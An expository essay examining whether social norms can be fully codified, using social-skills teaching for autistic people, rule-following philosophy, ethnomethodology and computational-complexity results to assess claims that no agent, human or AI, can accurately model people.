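# Social complexity and the limits of modelling people: what attempts to teach social rules to autistic people show

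## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People keep a certain distance when they stand and talk to each other, but most could not say how large it is, and hardly anyone learned it as a number. This makes it hard for an adult to explain to a child who stands too close. Nautilus' *Cracking the Social Code* (2013) reprints one attempt, a "social story", which is a short first-person text that a parent or teacher writes for an autistic child about a situation that keeps going wrong. In this one, the child reads that classmates feel crowded and sometimes get angry, and that the child can back up and stand three feet away from friends when they talk.

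A rule to stand three feet from other people works for most of a school day, but that is too far for whispering a secret or chatting in a noisy canteen, and nobody can keep to it in a full lift. A parent could write an exception for each case and add that the child should watch whether a friend steps back. But the child would then need another rule for telling a step back from a shift of weight. People who already keep the right distance adjust it all day without consulting rules like these.

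Psychologists, teachers and autistic people have spent decades trying to put social rules into words, with mixed results. Some people draw a much broader conclusion from these difficulties, that social life is too intricate for any agent, human or artificial, to model people accurately. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what the terms mean.

### Autism, theory of mind, norms and codification

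*Finding connection* (2026), from the Waisman Center, a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, describes autism as a developmental disability that results from differences in how the brain is wired. Autistic people have difficulties with social communication and show restrictive or repetitive behaviours, which vary greatly in kind and severity. Some talk fluently and live independently, while others speak few words or none and need help through the day. Research on social rules draws largely on fluent speakers, partly because its usual methods, such as group discussions and questions about a story, require fluent speech, so its findings may not hold for other autistic people.

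Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. It is called a "theory" because people can't observe another person's beliefs directly and have to infer them from words and behaviour. In 1985 psychologists proposed that autistic people have difficulty with this, based on the false-belief test, in which a child predicts what someone with a mistaken belief will do. The Transmitter's *'Theory of mind' in autism* follows the idea from its early success, when some researchers thought it explained everything about autism, through a long decline to a partial revival.

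A social norm is a shared expectation, usually unwritten, about which behaviour is appropriate in a situation. In *Norms not rules*, Woodard uses chess to separate norms from rules. The rules set out how each piece moves and what counts as checkmate, while norms determine whether the players may chat, which differs between a private game and a tournament. Woodard adds that norms can feel like rules to autistic people because others react to a breach with disbelief or offence. Ausome Training's *Can we talk about Social Norms?* quotes a definition that also treats norms as a way to predict what people will do, which makes them relevant to an argument about models. Using a norm to predict behaviour doesn't require approving of it. The same page notes that Irish society for decades accepted the confinement of women who became pregnant outside marriage.

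Codification means stating a norm or skill as explicit rules that someone could follow without already having the skill. A child who stands too close to people can't follow "Stand at a comfortable distance", because the child doesn't know what distance others find comfortable. The child could follow "Stand three feet away", but that rule is wrong in a crowded lift. Social skills courses, which teach such rules to groups from a manual, are the most organised attempt at codification.

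Non-autistic people also learn social rules through explicit teaching. The blog Real Social Skills objects to the belief that they all pick up these rules automatically, and points to practice interviews, college career centres and the workplace column Ask A Manager, all aimed at the general public. People use these resources, so codifying social rules evidently helps some of them, but how far codification can go is an open question.

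### The argument in steps

A model of a person, in the sense that matters here, is anything an agent uses to predict or interpret what a person thinks, means or does. It may be a list of rules, a trained computer program or a friend's unspoken familiarity. With that in hand, the argument runs:

1. Social behaviour depends on subtle norms, most of them unwritten.
2. Long efforts to state those norms for autistic people have fallen short.
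3. An accurate model of people would have to include those norms.
4. Therefore no agent, human or artificial, can have an accurate model of people.

This report reconstructs the argument from scattered claims, and there seems to be no canonical text for it. People who otherwise disagree accept the first premise. In *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, calls norms "intuitively obvious to most people" and describes teaching them to robots as a novel challenge. The agency was funding work on giving robots a sense of norms at the time. Birhane's *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity* (2021) makes a claim close to the conclusion, drawing on complexity science and theories of embodied cognition to argue that people, embedded in social systems, are "indeterminable and unpredictable".

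The closest thing to a full published version of this argument is Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software to build a machine with human-level general intelligence. That would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They conclude that the machine is impossible because the brain is a complex system and nobody can build such a model of a complex system. One chapter extends the argument to social interaction. But they base their case on the mathematics of complex systems and don't draw on attempts to teach autistic people. Their claim is also narrower because it is about what machines cannot do, and people plainly do get along with one another.

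*Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to making the link with autism. It argues that general intelligence does not bring every particular skill with it, since many autistic people have full general intelligence and still have social difficulties. Contrary to the argument above, it holds that a superintelligence, meaning a mind far beyond the human level, "likely could" acquire the missing skills, though perhaps only after a long time.

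Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because they allow for a model that nobody can put into words. The argument needs a further assumption, usually left unstated, that no agent can acquire by other means what people have failed to state for a learner. It also depends on an ambiguity in the word "accurate", which can mean complete or good enough for a purpose. A complete model would give the right prediction or interpretation in every situation, and it is easy to believe that nobody has one, since even old friends misread each other. But most people have a model that is good enough for a purpose such as not crowding a classmate.

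Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if no solution can exist for mathematical reasons alone. They claim mathematical impossibility. Decades of disappointing courses could support at most a claim of technical impossibility, because they are evidence only about methods people have tried.

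The second premise is also open to question, because the shortfall may have causes other than the subtlety of norms. In a philosophy dissertation, *Autism, Allocentrism and the Moral Significance of Manners*, Shope (2021) argues that existing systems of etiquette are part of the cause of autistic people's difficulties with them. Karla Fisher, who runs an online page for autistic people and is quoted in Nautilus, denies that there is any code to crack. In her view, autistic people's social abilities are good enough when their surroundings are supportive and they feel safe. If either is right, a poor result from a course partly measures how well other people's conventions fit autistic people, and doesn't tell us how complicated human behaviour is.

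The third premise may also be too strong. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (2025) lists the belief that every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind as one of four common misconceptions. Queuing for a bus, for example, requires very little. Behaviour that is hard to describe need not have a complicated source, and some coordination may rest on simple regularities. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports the researcher Douglas Guilbeault's view that a few simple rules may let people find common ground although they see only limited data about one another, and that an equation can describe this. His suggestion concerns one kind of coordination, and it would be rash to extend it to irony or tact.

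### Three failures that look alike

Saying that social rules "cannot be taught" may mean that nobody can state the rule, that the learner cannot apply a stated rule in time, or that no method predicts the behaviour. The argument treats these three claims as one, although they have very different consequences.

People often cannot state a rule, even one they have completely mastered. MIT Media Lab's *The limits of explainability* describes how infants form an intuitive understanding of the complex systems around them, such as stairs, snowy mountains, parents and friends, and says that much of what people know cannot be reduced to words. For example, the adult who cannot explain conversational distance still stands in the right place and notices at once when someone else does not, but her inability to explain it is a problem for the child who depends on her explanation.

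When a learner knows a rule but fails to apply it in time, the limit lies in the learner's resources, such as speed or attention. A child may know the three-foot rule and still be estimating the distance when the friend has finished her question. The Transmitter reports that plenty of autistic people pass theory of mind tests while their everyday social behaviour remains atypical, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in applying what they know. But researchers are unsure what the tests measure, which could also explain the mismatch. In any case, a limit of speed or attention depends on the learner and the setting, and more time, a quieter room or a faster processor would raise it.

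The argument's conclusion requires a limit that holds for every agent, however fast it is and however it acquired its knowledge. Of the three failures, only a failure to predict would imply such a limit, because it would mean that no method, explicit or learned, could anticipate what people do or interpret what they mean.

In *How Autistic Supercharmers Develop*, defenderofbasic argues that a phone call can be predictable even though the caller cannot plan it in advance. Someone ringing to make an appointment might give all the information at once, or say hello and wait for a question, and neither order is always correct. The post borrows Stephen Wolfram's term "computational irreducibility", which refers to processes whose outcome can be found only by running them step by step. Yet it calls the pattern "perfectly predictable" once the caller attends to their own emotional state and the other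 person's reaction to it. It says the caller should learn a Markov chain, which is a set of probabilities for the next state given the present one. "Perfectly" is surely too strong, and the post offers no data, but the position is coherent, because a call without a script can still be predictable from one turn to the next.

A real failure of prediction would require breaking at least one of two conditions that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant set for learning from examples. *The Un-Modeled World* (2025), an essay on law and machine learning, describes both. The first, learnable regularity, is that there is a pattern a learner can find with enough data or a well-chosen model. The second, contextual invariance, is that the learner uses the pattern in a situation similar to the one where it learned it. The essay uses the board game Go to show how the second condition can fail. If the human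 champion Ke Jie changed the rules so that pieces could be captured only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained.

To show that no agent can model people, then, someone would have to show that social behaviour lacks regularity or changes faster than any learner can follow. Landgrebe and Smith make this sort of claim when they say that nobody can collect representative samples of human dialogue to train a neural network on. Their claim is about conversation and data, so the success or failure of a social skills course hardly tests it. Ordinary experience already counts against the more sweeping claim that no agent can model people. People keep the right distance, take turns on the telephone and get most jokes, and they learned to do so from a limited number of examples.

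### What a model of a person might deliver

"Predicting people" covers several jobs. Conversational distance can illustrate four of them.

| What the model delivers | An example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| A group's average judgement | Do pupils at this school generally find two feet too close? | The answer agrees with a survey of the pupils |
| One person's choice | Will Anna step back if a classmate comes that close? | Anna does what the model predicted |
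| The meaning of one remark | Anna says "You're very friendly today." Is it a complaint? | The reading agrees with what Anna meant |
| Smooth live interaction | Can a newcomer talk with Anna for ten minutes without awkwardness? | Both of them find that the conversation went well |

Predicting a group well does not mean predicting each member well. If 70 of 100 pupils find two feet too close, a model that always answers "too close" gets the majority view right but is wrong about 30 pupils. To do better, it needs facts about each pupil, which a larger survey of the whole school would not supply. Birhane argues that when machine learning finds patterns in behaviour, it often picks up established norms, conventions and stereotypes, and that using these patterns to predict what people at the margins of society will do harms them. This is a good objection to using the average to predict what each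 person will do, but it leaves open how well a model could do with detailed information about one person. Birhane also half concedes that a group's norms can be learned.

The same remark can mean different things on different occasions. Anna's sentence may be a compliment on Monday and a complaint on Tuesday. A hearer who knows how pupils in general feel about distance, and even that Anna will step back, still has to work out what she means by it each time.

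In live interaction, people have to reply within moments, so a conversation may go badly even when someone has a good model of the other person, if they work out the right reading ten seconds late. Each reply also changes what the other person does next. Leyla Isik, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Marketplace's *AI can't read the room* (2025) that a system which interacts with people has to know what they are about to do next, and gave the example of a self-driving car that must turn left across oncoming traffic. But people in a live conversation can also help each other. Someone who misses the point of a remark can ask, so the conversation may go well even if their model of the other person is rather poor.

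There is some direct evidence that these abilities are separate. Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions* reports a Johns Hopkins study that compared people and more than 350 AI models on short videos of social scenes. People described the scenes better than all of the models did. Language models were better at guessing how humans would interpret a clip, while video models were better at predicting the viewers' brain activity. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so people may no longer be ahead. The difference between the two kinds of model is the more useful finding here, because judging "AI" by either measure alone would have been misleading.

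*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* generalizes this point, cautioning that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it, and that failure at something that looks obvious does not by itself show a lack of general intelligence. Cowen and Dawson (2009) had made a similar argument about people in *What does the Turing test really mean?* The Turing test asks whether judges who exchange typed messages with a machine can tell it from a person. Cowen and Dawson point out that some autistic people might well fail the test because their answers could seem "off" to the judges, and that failing to imitate the expected manner would not show that they lacked intelligence.

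Much the same is true of social skills courses. They teach explicit rules to make live interaction smoother, but live interaction is the hardest test of both how well a rule is worded and how quickly the learner can apply it. An autistic student who finds such a course useless at parties may still judge correctly what most people would call rude, or know exactly what a close friend will choose.

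## Philosophical arguments that social rules cannot be fully written down

Several philosophers and sociologists have argued that any list of rules, however carefully written, leaves something for the reader to supply. If they are right, choosing better rules would not solve the problems of courses that teach social norms to autistic people. None of them was writing about such courses, so applying their arguments here takes some care.

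### A rule does not fix its own application

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) compares a rule to a signpost. A walker goes the way the finger points, but nothing on the post rules out going the opposite way, or leaving the road for the fields further on. Someone could add a notice explaining how to read signposts, but the walker would then have to know how to read the notice. A table that pairs written signs with pictures of building stones raises the same difficulty. People normally read straight across each row, and a diagram with arrows could show them to do so, but they would also have to know how to follow the arrows.

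His best-known example is a pupil who is learning to continue number series. The pupil does well in exercises up to 1000. Then the teacher asks him to go on adding 2 beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they fit his understanding of the order as well as they fit the teacher's. He took it to mean adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. The argument that comes out of these examples has four steps:

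1. Any finite set of examples or instructions fits more than one way of going on.
2. Someone can add a second rule about how to apply the first.
3. The second rule is also a finite set of words or signs, so it too fits more than one way of going on.
4. Therefore rules alone never settle what to do next.

Wittgenstein still thinks that people can follow rules. The regress starts only if following a rule always means interpreting it first, and he thinks people can also grasp a rule without interpreting it, as their actions show. They have learned to react to signposts in a certain way, and there is a settled custom of using them. A signpost is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances. He adds that people can imagine a doubt without anyone actually having it. A person could wonder each morning whether an abyss lies behind the front door, but people open their doors without checking.

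He even suggests that the instruction "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly well. It does for a listener who shares the speaker's training, but the child who crowds classmates doesn't share it. So the regress is harmless among people who learned the same customs, but becomes a practical problem when a teacher writes instructions for somebody who didn't.

Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Es braucht die Regel nicht*, call the lesson of these passages "far from settled" and ask whether they lead to a sceptical paradox. Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that they do, because no fact about a person makes it true that he meant adding 2 and not the pupil's odd rule. The case against codifying social rules needs only a weaker claim than Kripke's, that the words of a rule don't determine how to apply it.

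### The unstated "et cetera"

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life together. *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (Garfinkel, 1967) describes an exercise in which he asked students to write down a conversation in two columns, with what the speakers said on the left and what they understood on the right. In one conversation, a husband tells his wife that Dana put a penny in a parking meter that day without being picked up. The right-hand column explains that Dana is their four-year-old son, that the husband was bringing him home from nursery school, and that until then someone had always had to lift him to reach the meter. The wife asks, "Did you take him to the record store?" Her question makes sense once the reader infers from the penny in the meter that father and son had stopped somewhere.

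The right-hand column is much longer than the left, and it is still incomplete. Elsewhere in the book, Garfinkel describes pressing students to make such a column more exact, a task that grew as they worked on it. When he told them to assume he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and said the task was impossible. He thought the difficulty went beyond the amount of writing, because each explanation introduced new matters that needed explaining. This problem is very like Wittgenstein's regress.

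People who agree on a rule can't foresee every case it will apply to, so they take for granted that it also covers cases nobody mentioned. Garfinkel calls this assumption an "et cetera" clause. When an unmentioned case comes up, people decide what the rule had meant all along. He saw this even in a study of coders who followed written instructions to transfer a clinic's records to a standard form. The coders used what they already knew about the clinic to decide what the instructions must mean, although the coding was meant to find out how the clinic worked. *Ethnomethodology* (vom Lehn, 2017) makes the more general point that rules are too generic to define concrete action.

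In another exercise, 23 students insisted that a friend or acquaintance explain an ordinary remark, and they reported 25 conversations. When one woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant, and she replied with hostility that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. When a man asked "How are you?", another student replied "How am I in regard to what?" and listed options that included health and finances. The man went red and said that he was only trying to be polite. One student's fiancée treated the questions as reasonable for a minute and a half, then grew nervous, demanded that the student stop and hid her face behind a magazine.

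People leave things out to save time, but they also seem to expect others to fill in the gaps, and may take offence when asked to spell things out. So the rule "If you don't understand, ask" also has an unstated "et cetera", because a learner has to know which questions are acceptable and how many they can ask.

Garfinkel also had students act like polite lodgers in their own homes. This was one of the exercises now called breaching experiments, because they break expectations on purpose. Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World* reports that the families could no longer make sense of what was happening. One student's sister answered coldly, "We're not rats, you know," even after hearing the explanation.

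These exercises are weak evidence that nobody could write the expectations down. The students reported on their own friends and families, and Garfinkel chose the excerpts. Some of the anger may have been a response to the students' persistence, which would annoy people whatever the topic. The two-column exercise slightly supports the view that the expectations can be written down, since a stranger who reads the right-hand column can follow a conversation that would otherwise be baffling.

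Garfinkel also notes that each member of the couple waited for the other to say more in order to learn what an earlier remark had been about. This matters more for a complete model, because if a remark's meaning is still open when someone makes it, there may be no single right reading for a model to find at that moment. That would limit how complete a model could be, and people deal with the same limit by waiting to hear more.

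### Writing down "do not interrupt"

Children often hear the rule "Do not interrupt", which seems to mean only that they should stay silent while someone else is talking. A child who followed it strictly would not interrupt a guest to warn that a pan was on fire, so a teacher adds an exception for emergencies, and then more exceptions for other cases.

| Exception | A case that calls for it | What the learner must still judge |
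|---|---|---|
| Unless it is urgent | A pan catches fire | Is a waiting taxi urgent too? |
| Unless you are only showing that you are listening | A friend expects an "mm" or a "really?" now and then | How many of these begin to sound impatient? |
| Unless the speaker wants help | A friend is hunting for a name | Would she prefer to find it herself? |
| Unless a mistake makes the rest pointless | A colleague is planning lunch at a restaurant that has closed | Does this mistake matter enough? |
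| Unless the speaker has gone on too long | One person is using up a whole meeting | How long is too long, and who may step in? |
| Unless everyone is talking at once and enjoying it | A family is retelling a favourite story | May a newcomer join in? |

Even the original rule is less clear than it looked, because the learner has to know whether someone is still talking. A speaker who has stopped may have finished or may be taking a breath. The teacher could tell the learner to wait for two seconds of silence, but the learner would then rarely get to speak among quick talkers, and would still interrupt someone who pauses for three seconds to think.

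The teacher faces a similar choice with each vague word in the table. She can replace "urgent" with a list, such as fire, injury and a child near a road. Anyone can follow the list, but it will be wrong about any emergency it omits. Or she can keep the word "urgent", and the rule will be right but useful mainly to people who already know what others consider urgent.

The exceptions also conflict. Suppose a friend in tears has been talking about her father's illness for forty minutes. Most people would let her continue. The teacher could add that nobody should interrupt a person who is upset. But if the friend's last train leaves in five minutes, it would be kinder to interrupt her. Ranking the exceptions would settle this case, but the ranking would soon give the wrong answer in another, and the learner would have to notice that.

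The list can still be useful. A learner who knows the six exceptions will probably go wrong less often than one who knows only the bare rule, and the cases still left to judgement may be fairly rare. Even if the argument is right that some cases will always be left over, we would have to count them to learn whether they make up one conversation in two or one in a thousand. Whether a list of rules is good enough for a purpose depends on how common those cases are.

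### Competence without a code

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argues that no set of rules can fully capture knowledge of how to act. He uses kindness as an example. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell treats this sensitivity as a form of knowledge. However subtle the rules someone wrote to capture it, a case would arise in which applying them mechanically struck the kind person as wrong. This would happen because her understanding went beyond the rules from the start, not because she had changed her mind about kindness. Philosophers call this feature of practical knowledge uncodifiability.

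McDowell argues that a kind person's judgements can be consistent, rather than mere whims, without following a hidden principle. He compares them to continuing a number series by adding 2. This is a very clear case of consistent thinking, yet even here the formula doesn't guarantee the next step. People agree on the next number because they share a way of continuing the series. It is therefore unreasonable to demand a firmer basis for consistency in kindness than in arithmetic.

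This answer removes an objection to uncodifiability, but it doesn't prove that every code of conduct will fail. The claim that a troublesome case will always turn up rests largely on experience with codes. It is convincing for kindness and tact, but less so for conventions such as the order in which to use cutlery, which etiquette books state well enough.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raise a different objection in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, often in agreement with one another. It would be very strange if those cases had nothing in common, so there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state. A human or artificial learner could in principle pick up such a pattern.

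McDowell had given a partial answer in an earlier paper, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He doubts that an outsider who didn't understand what a community cares about could work out how its members would apply such a word to new cases. If he is right, a program trained on thousands of examples of kindness might do well on similar cases and make mistakes on unfamiliar ones. The prediction applies to learned models as well as written codes, but the argument alone doesn't show that it is true, so it needs testing.

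### Knowledge that belongs to a society

Tacit knowledge is what people know but haven't put into words. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides it into three kinds, according to why it stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise that someone else needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Physicists can write down a formula for keeping a bicycle upright, but nobody can apply it quickly enough while riding. Collins suggests that in much weaker gravity, where a bicycle would topple slowly, a rider might be able to balance by following the formula.

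Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person acquires it only by taking part in that society. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic. The rider has to know how drivers and cyclists give way to each other, which differs between countries and can change. A newcomer learns this by riding among people who already know it, and the knowledge of someone who moves away gradually goes out of date.

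Designers of social skills courses can fill gaps in relational knowledge by finding out what learners don't know. Even an excellent manual would fail to teach collective knowledge, because the manual doesn't change after it is printed, while the society that uses the norms does.

Collins's best-known evidence is a 1974 study of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None of the laboratories he looked at had built a working one from written sources alone. The scientists who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. But some of what they learned was what he later called relational knowledge. For instance, the length of an electrical lead mattered, and anyone who knew this could have written it down. So the study shows how much instructions leave out, but it doesn't establish that some knowledge belongs only to a society.

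Collins's argument applies to learned models more plausibly than the others do, because it concerns how an agent acquires knowledge as well as how that knowledge could be stated. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argues that no computer will be fully fluent in a human language until it is embedded in human society. A program trained once on old text would resemble an emigrant whose manners are twenty years out of date. In Valiant's terms, it would lack contextual invariance, because it would apply the patterns it had learned to a society that had since changed.

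Even so, the argument does not rule out an accurate model. People have collective tacit knowledge, so some agents can acquire it, and nothing in the argument shows that an artificial agent could never take part in a society. Collins himself also holds that someone can become fluent in the language of a field by talking with its practitioners for a long time, without ever doing the work. He calls this interactional expertise, and he acquired it himself by talking with physicists who study gravitational waves. If talk alone can give a person this expertise, a machine that learns from vast amounts of written talk may acquire some of it too, though it would take tests of such machines to show how much.

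### Which facts matter

In the "do not interrupt" example, the learner had to notice the friend's tears and then the time of her train. Neither fact is in the original rule, and no list could include everything that might matter in a conversation. This problem of relevance was central to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's case against the artificial intelligence of his day, which relied on explicit facts and rules.

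Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, points out that a request to stay near someone means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to an astronaut exploring the moon with a colleague. A program that handles the request by rule must first recognise the context. It can do so only by picking out certain features of the scene, but which features count depends on a wider context, which the program must also recognise. Dreyfus thinks people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with a body and purposes that make some things stand out, and so never start from a neutral list of facts.

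His argument was against explicit rules, and in the 1992 edition of the book he accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples, don't need anyone to supply them. But he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their sense of which things are similar, and that this might require a body and needs like ours. As with McDowell, the remaining doubt is about how a learner will treat new cases.

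*Autistic Children*, a section of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986), starts from the idea that a child must learn separate rules for physical things and for people, and must learn to keep the two sets apart. A child who never formed that division would have to look for principles that work in every realm at once, and would find "no simple rules at all that work across so large a range". Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggests that this could explain some aspects of autism.

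He offers no data for this and says that nobody knows the causes. His description of autistic children as "unhappy individuals" who don't communicate effectively with other people is also badly out of date. Above all, his remark is about rules that would have to cover people and objects together, so it gives no reason to think that social life on its own lacks usable rules. He assumes that most children learn some.

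In "Simulation, Theory, and Content" (1996), the philosopher Jane Heal applied the problem of relevance to understanding other people. She was arguing against the view that people predict each other using a theory of how minds work. Suppose Anna's train is cancelled on the morning of a dentist's appointment, and a friend wants to predict what she will decide. The answer depends on which of Anna's beliefs are relevant. The bus timetable probably matters, but so might a football match that will block the roads, or something her sister said about borrowing the car. Almost any fact could be relevant to almost any question. A theory that predicted Anna's conclusion would therefore have to include a general account of relevance, which nobody has.

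But friends make such predictions all the time. Heal argues that they do this by thinking about the same subject themselves. The friend starts from what Anna knows and wants, considers how to get to the dentist, and expects Anna to reach the same conclusion. Heal later called this co-cognition. The friend doesn't need a list of relevant facts about Anna's mind, because the friend's own mind picks out what is relevant to trains and dentists.

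Heal limits her claim to cases in which one thought leads to another because of what the thoughts are about, so it doesn't cover the effects of alcohol, exhaustion or panic. A sober person can't predict what a drunk person will do just by thinking the problem through. They also need to know something about how alcohol affects people.

Her argument excludes an explicit theory of what is relevant to what, but not every mechanism for picking out relevant facts. Brains are physical systems, and they do this reasonably well without such a theory. A trained program might do the same, unless brains have something that no other system could have.

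### An agent whose thinking is unlike ours

Co-cognition works only to the extent that two thinkers draw the same conclusions from the same beliefs. An agent that reasoned very differently from the person it was predicting could not rely on it. A strong chess program that predicted a beginner's next move by choosing its own would often be wrong, because it would choose a better move. People who tried to predict the program's move by asking what they would do would be wrong too.

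Wittgenstein imagines a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. He also says that a traveller may master a strange country's language and still not understand its people, and that "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." In his view, shared human behaviour is what allows anyone to interpret an unknown language. An agent without it would have to compensate in some other way.

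It could try to learn how people think as a subject in its own right. In chess, for example, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues reported in 2020 that a program trained on ordinary players' games predicted such players' moves better than stronger chess programs did. So a system can learn to predict human choices without relying on its own best judgement. But apart from facts about the player, everything that matters to a chess move is on the board or in the rules. There is no such limit on what could matter to Anna's decision about the dentist, so success at chess doesn't show that the same method would work for her.

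### What people cannot state they may still learn

English speakers say "a big red ball" and notice at once that "a red big ball" is odd. Few can state the rule for adjective order, and hardly any learned it as a rule. Children pick up most of their grammar from the speech around them. So people can learn what they can't fully state, and the same may be true of social norms.

Wittgenstein, writing about rules in general, says that a teacher whose pupil lacks a concept has to use examples and practice, and that in doing so "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself." He also says that some people can learn to tell whether someone's expression of feeling is genuine. They learn this through experience rather than by taking a course, though a teacher can occasionally give them the right tip. "There are also rules, but they do not form a system," and only experienced people can apply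 them correctly. He adds that those who know people better generally make better predictions about them. These remarks suggest that a manual can't fully teach this skill, but they also count against the idea that no agent can have a good model of people.

The same passage shows a weakness in the comparison with grammar. People mostly agree about colours, but they often disagree about whether a feeling is genuine, and one person may be certain while another can't see it at all. Someone learning grammar gets fairly consistent examples, whereas someone learning tact may hear from one friend that a remark was charming and from another that it was rude. They therefore need more examples, and probably have to keep track of whose opinion each one reflects.

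The regress of rules applies differently to learned models than to manuals. A trained network responds to its input much as a trained walker responds to a signpost, without having to look up a rule and then interpret it. Garfinkel's "et cetera" is also mainly a problem for written instructions, because a learner can pick up from examples how people usually fill the gaps.

But the first step of Wittgenstein's argument, that a finite set of examples fits more than one way of continuing, applies to anything that learns from examples. A network may match people on every case in its training and differ from them on the next, as the pupil did when he wrote 1004 after 1000. Children can go wrong in the same way, but their parents and friends react when they do. A program that still receives corrections can also discover its mistakes this way, while one whose training has ended will keep repeating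 them.

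## Formal arguments that no complete model of another mind is possible

A learner that picks up social norms from examples doesn't have to interpret written rules, but it still has to reach an answer with limited time and evidence. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have found limits that apply to any agent in that position, human or artificial, and several of their results bear on models of people. The mathematics is mostly sound, so how far these results apply to people depends largely on whether its assumptions fit them.

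### The cost of working out what someone wants

Suppose a friend describes Anna's state of mind by answering yes/no questions, such as whether she is in a hurry, whether she knows about the party, and whether she thinks the friend knows about it. Two questions allow four combinations of answers, and each further question doubles the number. Twenty questions allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Checking them all at one per second would take about twelve days.

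Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare this growth with an easier kind of problem, in which the number of steps is only the square of the input size. Their figures imply a hundredth of a millisecond per step.

| Input size (n) | Time for n² steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 130,312 days |
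| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10^17 years |

A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more questions in the same time, because each added question doubles the work and 2^10 is 1,024.

An agent with a shortcut wouldn't have to check every combination. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011), in *Intentional communication*, examined whether a shortcut could always work. In the model they use, an observer assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals, and reasons backwards from the actions with Bayes' rule:

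Pr(goals | actions, context) ∝ Pr(actions | goals, context) × Pr(goals | context)

A set of goals explains an action well if the person was likely to have those goals in the first place and someone with them would probably act that way. Say Anna steps back while a classmate is talking to her. He thinks there was a 20% chance that she wanted more room and a 5% chance that she wanted to see the clock behind him. If she wanted room, she would step back half the time, and if she wanted to see the clock, 40% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each goal gives 0.10 for wanting room and 0.02 for wanting to see the clock, so wanting room is five times as likely.

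With two goals the calculation is trivial. But people often pursue several goals at once, so the observer has to compare combinations of goals, and the number of combinations grows as shown in the table. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard. A method that solved it quickly in every case could therefore also be used to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The speaker's task of choosing actions that the hearer will interpret correctly is also NP-hard.

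### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If computer scientists are right, every method will be too slow on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare in practice. Deciding whether a set of parcels will fit into a given number of vans is NP-hard, yet delivery firms can load their vans every morning because they usually have a few spare vans or parcels of similar sizes. A manager who had to fill every van to the last centimetre with hundreds of odd-sized parcels might well run into a hard case.

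Van Rooij and colleagues looked for the conditions that make communication easy. They separate what a speaker wants to get across from her other goals. For example, a driver who signals to another driver that the other car's lights are off is also trying to drive safely and stay on her route. The hearer can work out the message quickly if the speaker has few other goals and either she is trying to convey only a few things or one reading is clearly the most probable. A clear signal isn't enough when she has many other goals. The speaker's task is easy if she has few goals of either kind and needs only a short series of actions to convey her message.

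For many NP-hard problems, a fast method that guarantees even a roughly correct answer would be just as surprising as one that guarantees an exact answer, so the difficulty may remain even if people need only a rough answer. Van Rooij and colleagues conjecture that their results carry over to approximate answers, but they accept that approximation can work well on inputs with the right structure. Whether it works for people therefore again depends on which situations they meet.

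Zeppi and Blokpoel asked whether social norms supply that structure. They were testing the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's "mindshaping" proposal that imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms make people more alike, and so easier to read. In Zeppi and Blokpoel's analysis, norms could help by limiting how many goals people pursue at once and by making behaviour less ambiguous. But in all the known results, inference is fast only if each goal also has few possible values, and they found no social mechanism that ensures this. People might meet this condition by considering only the relevant possibilities, but that brings back the problem of relevance.

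This casts doubt on how the argument against modelling people uses norms. People who follow the same norms do fewer surprising things, and a hearer can rule out most interpretations without considering them. For example, nearly everyone in a bus queue wants to get on the bus. The argument instead treats unwritten norms as a great mass of detail that a model would have to include.

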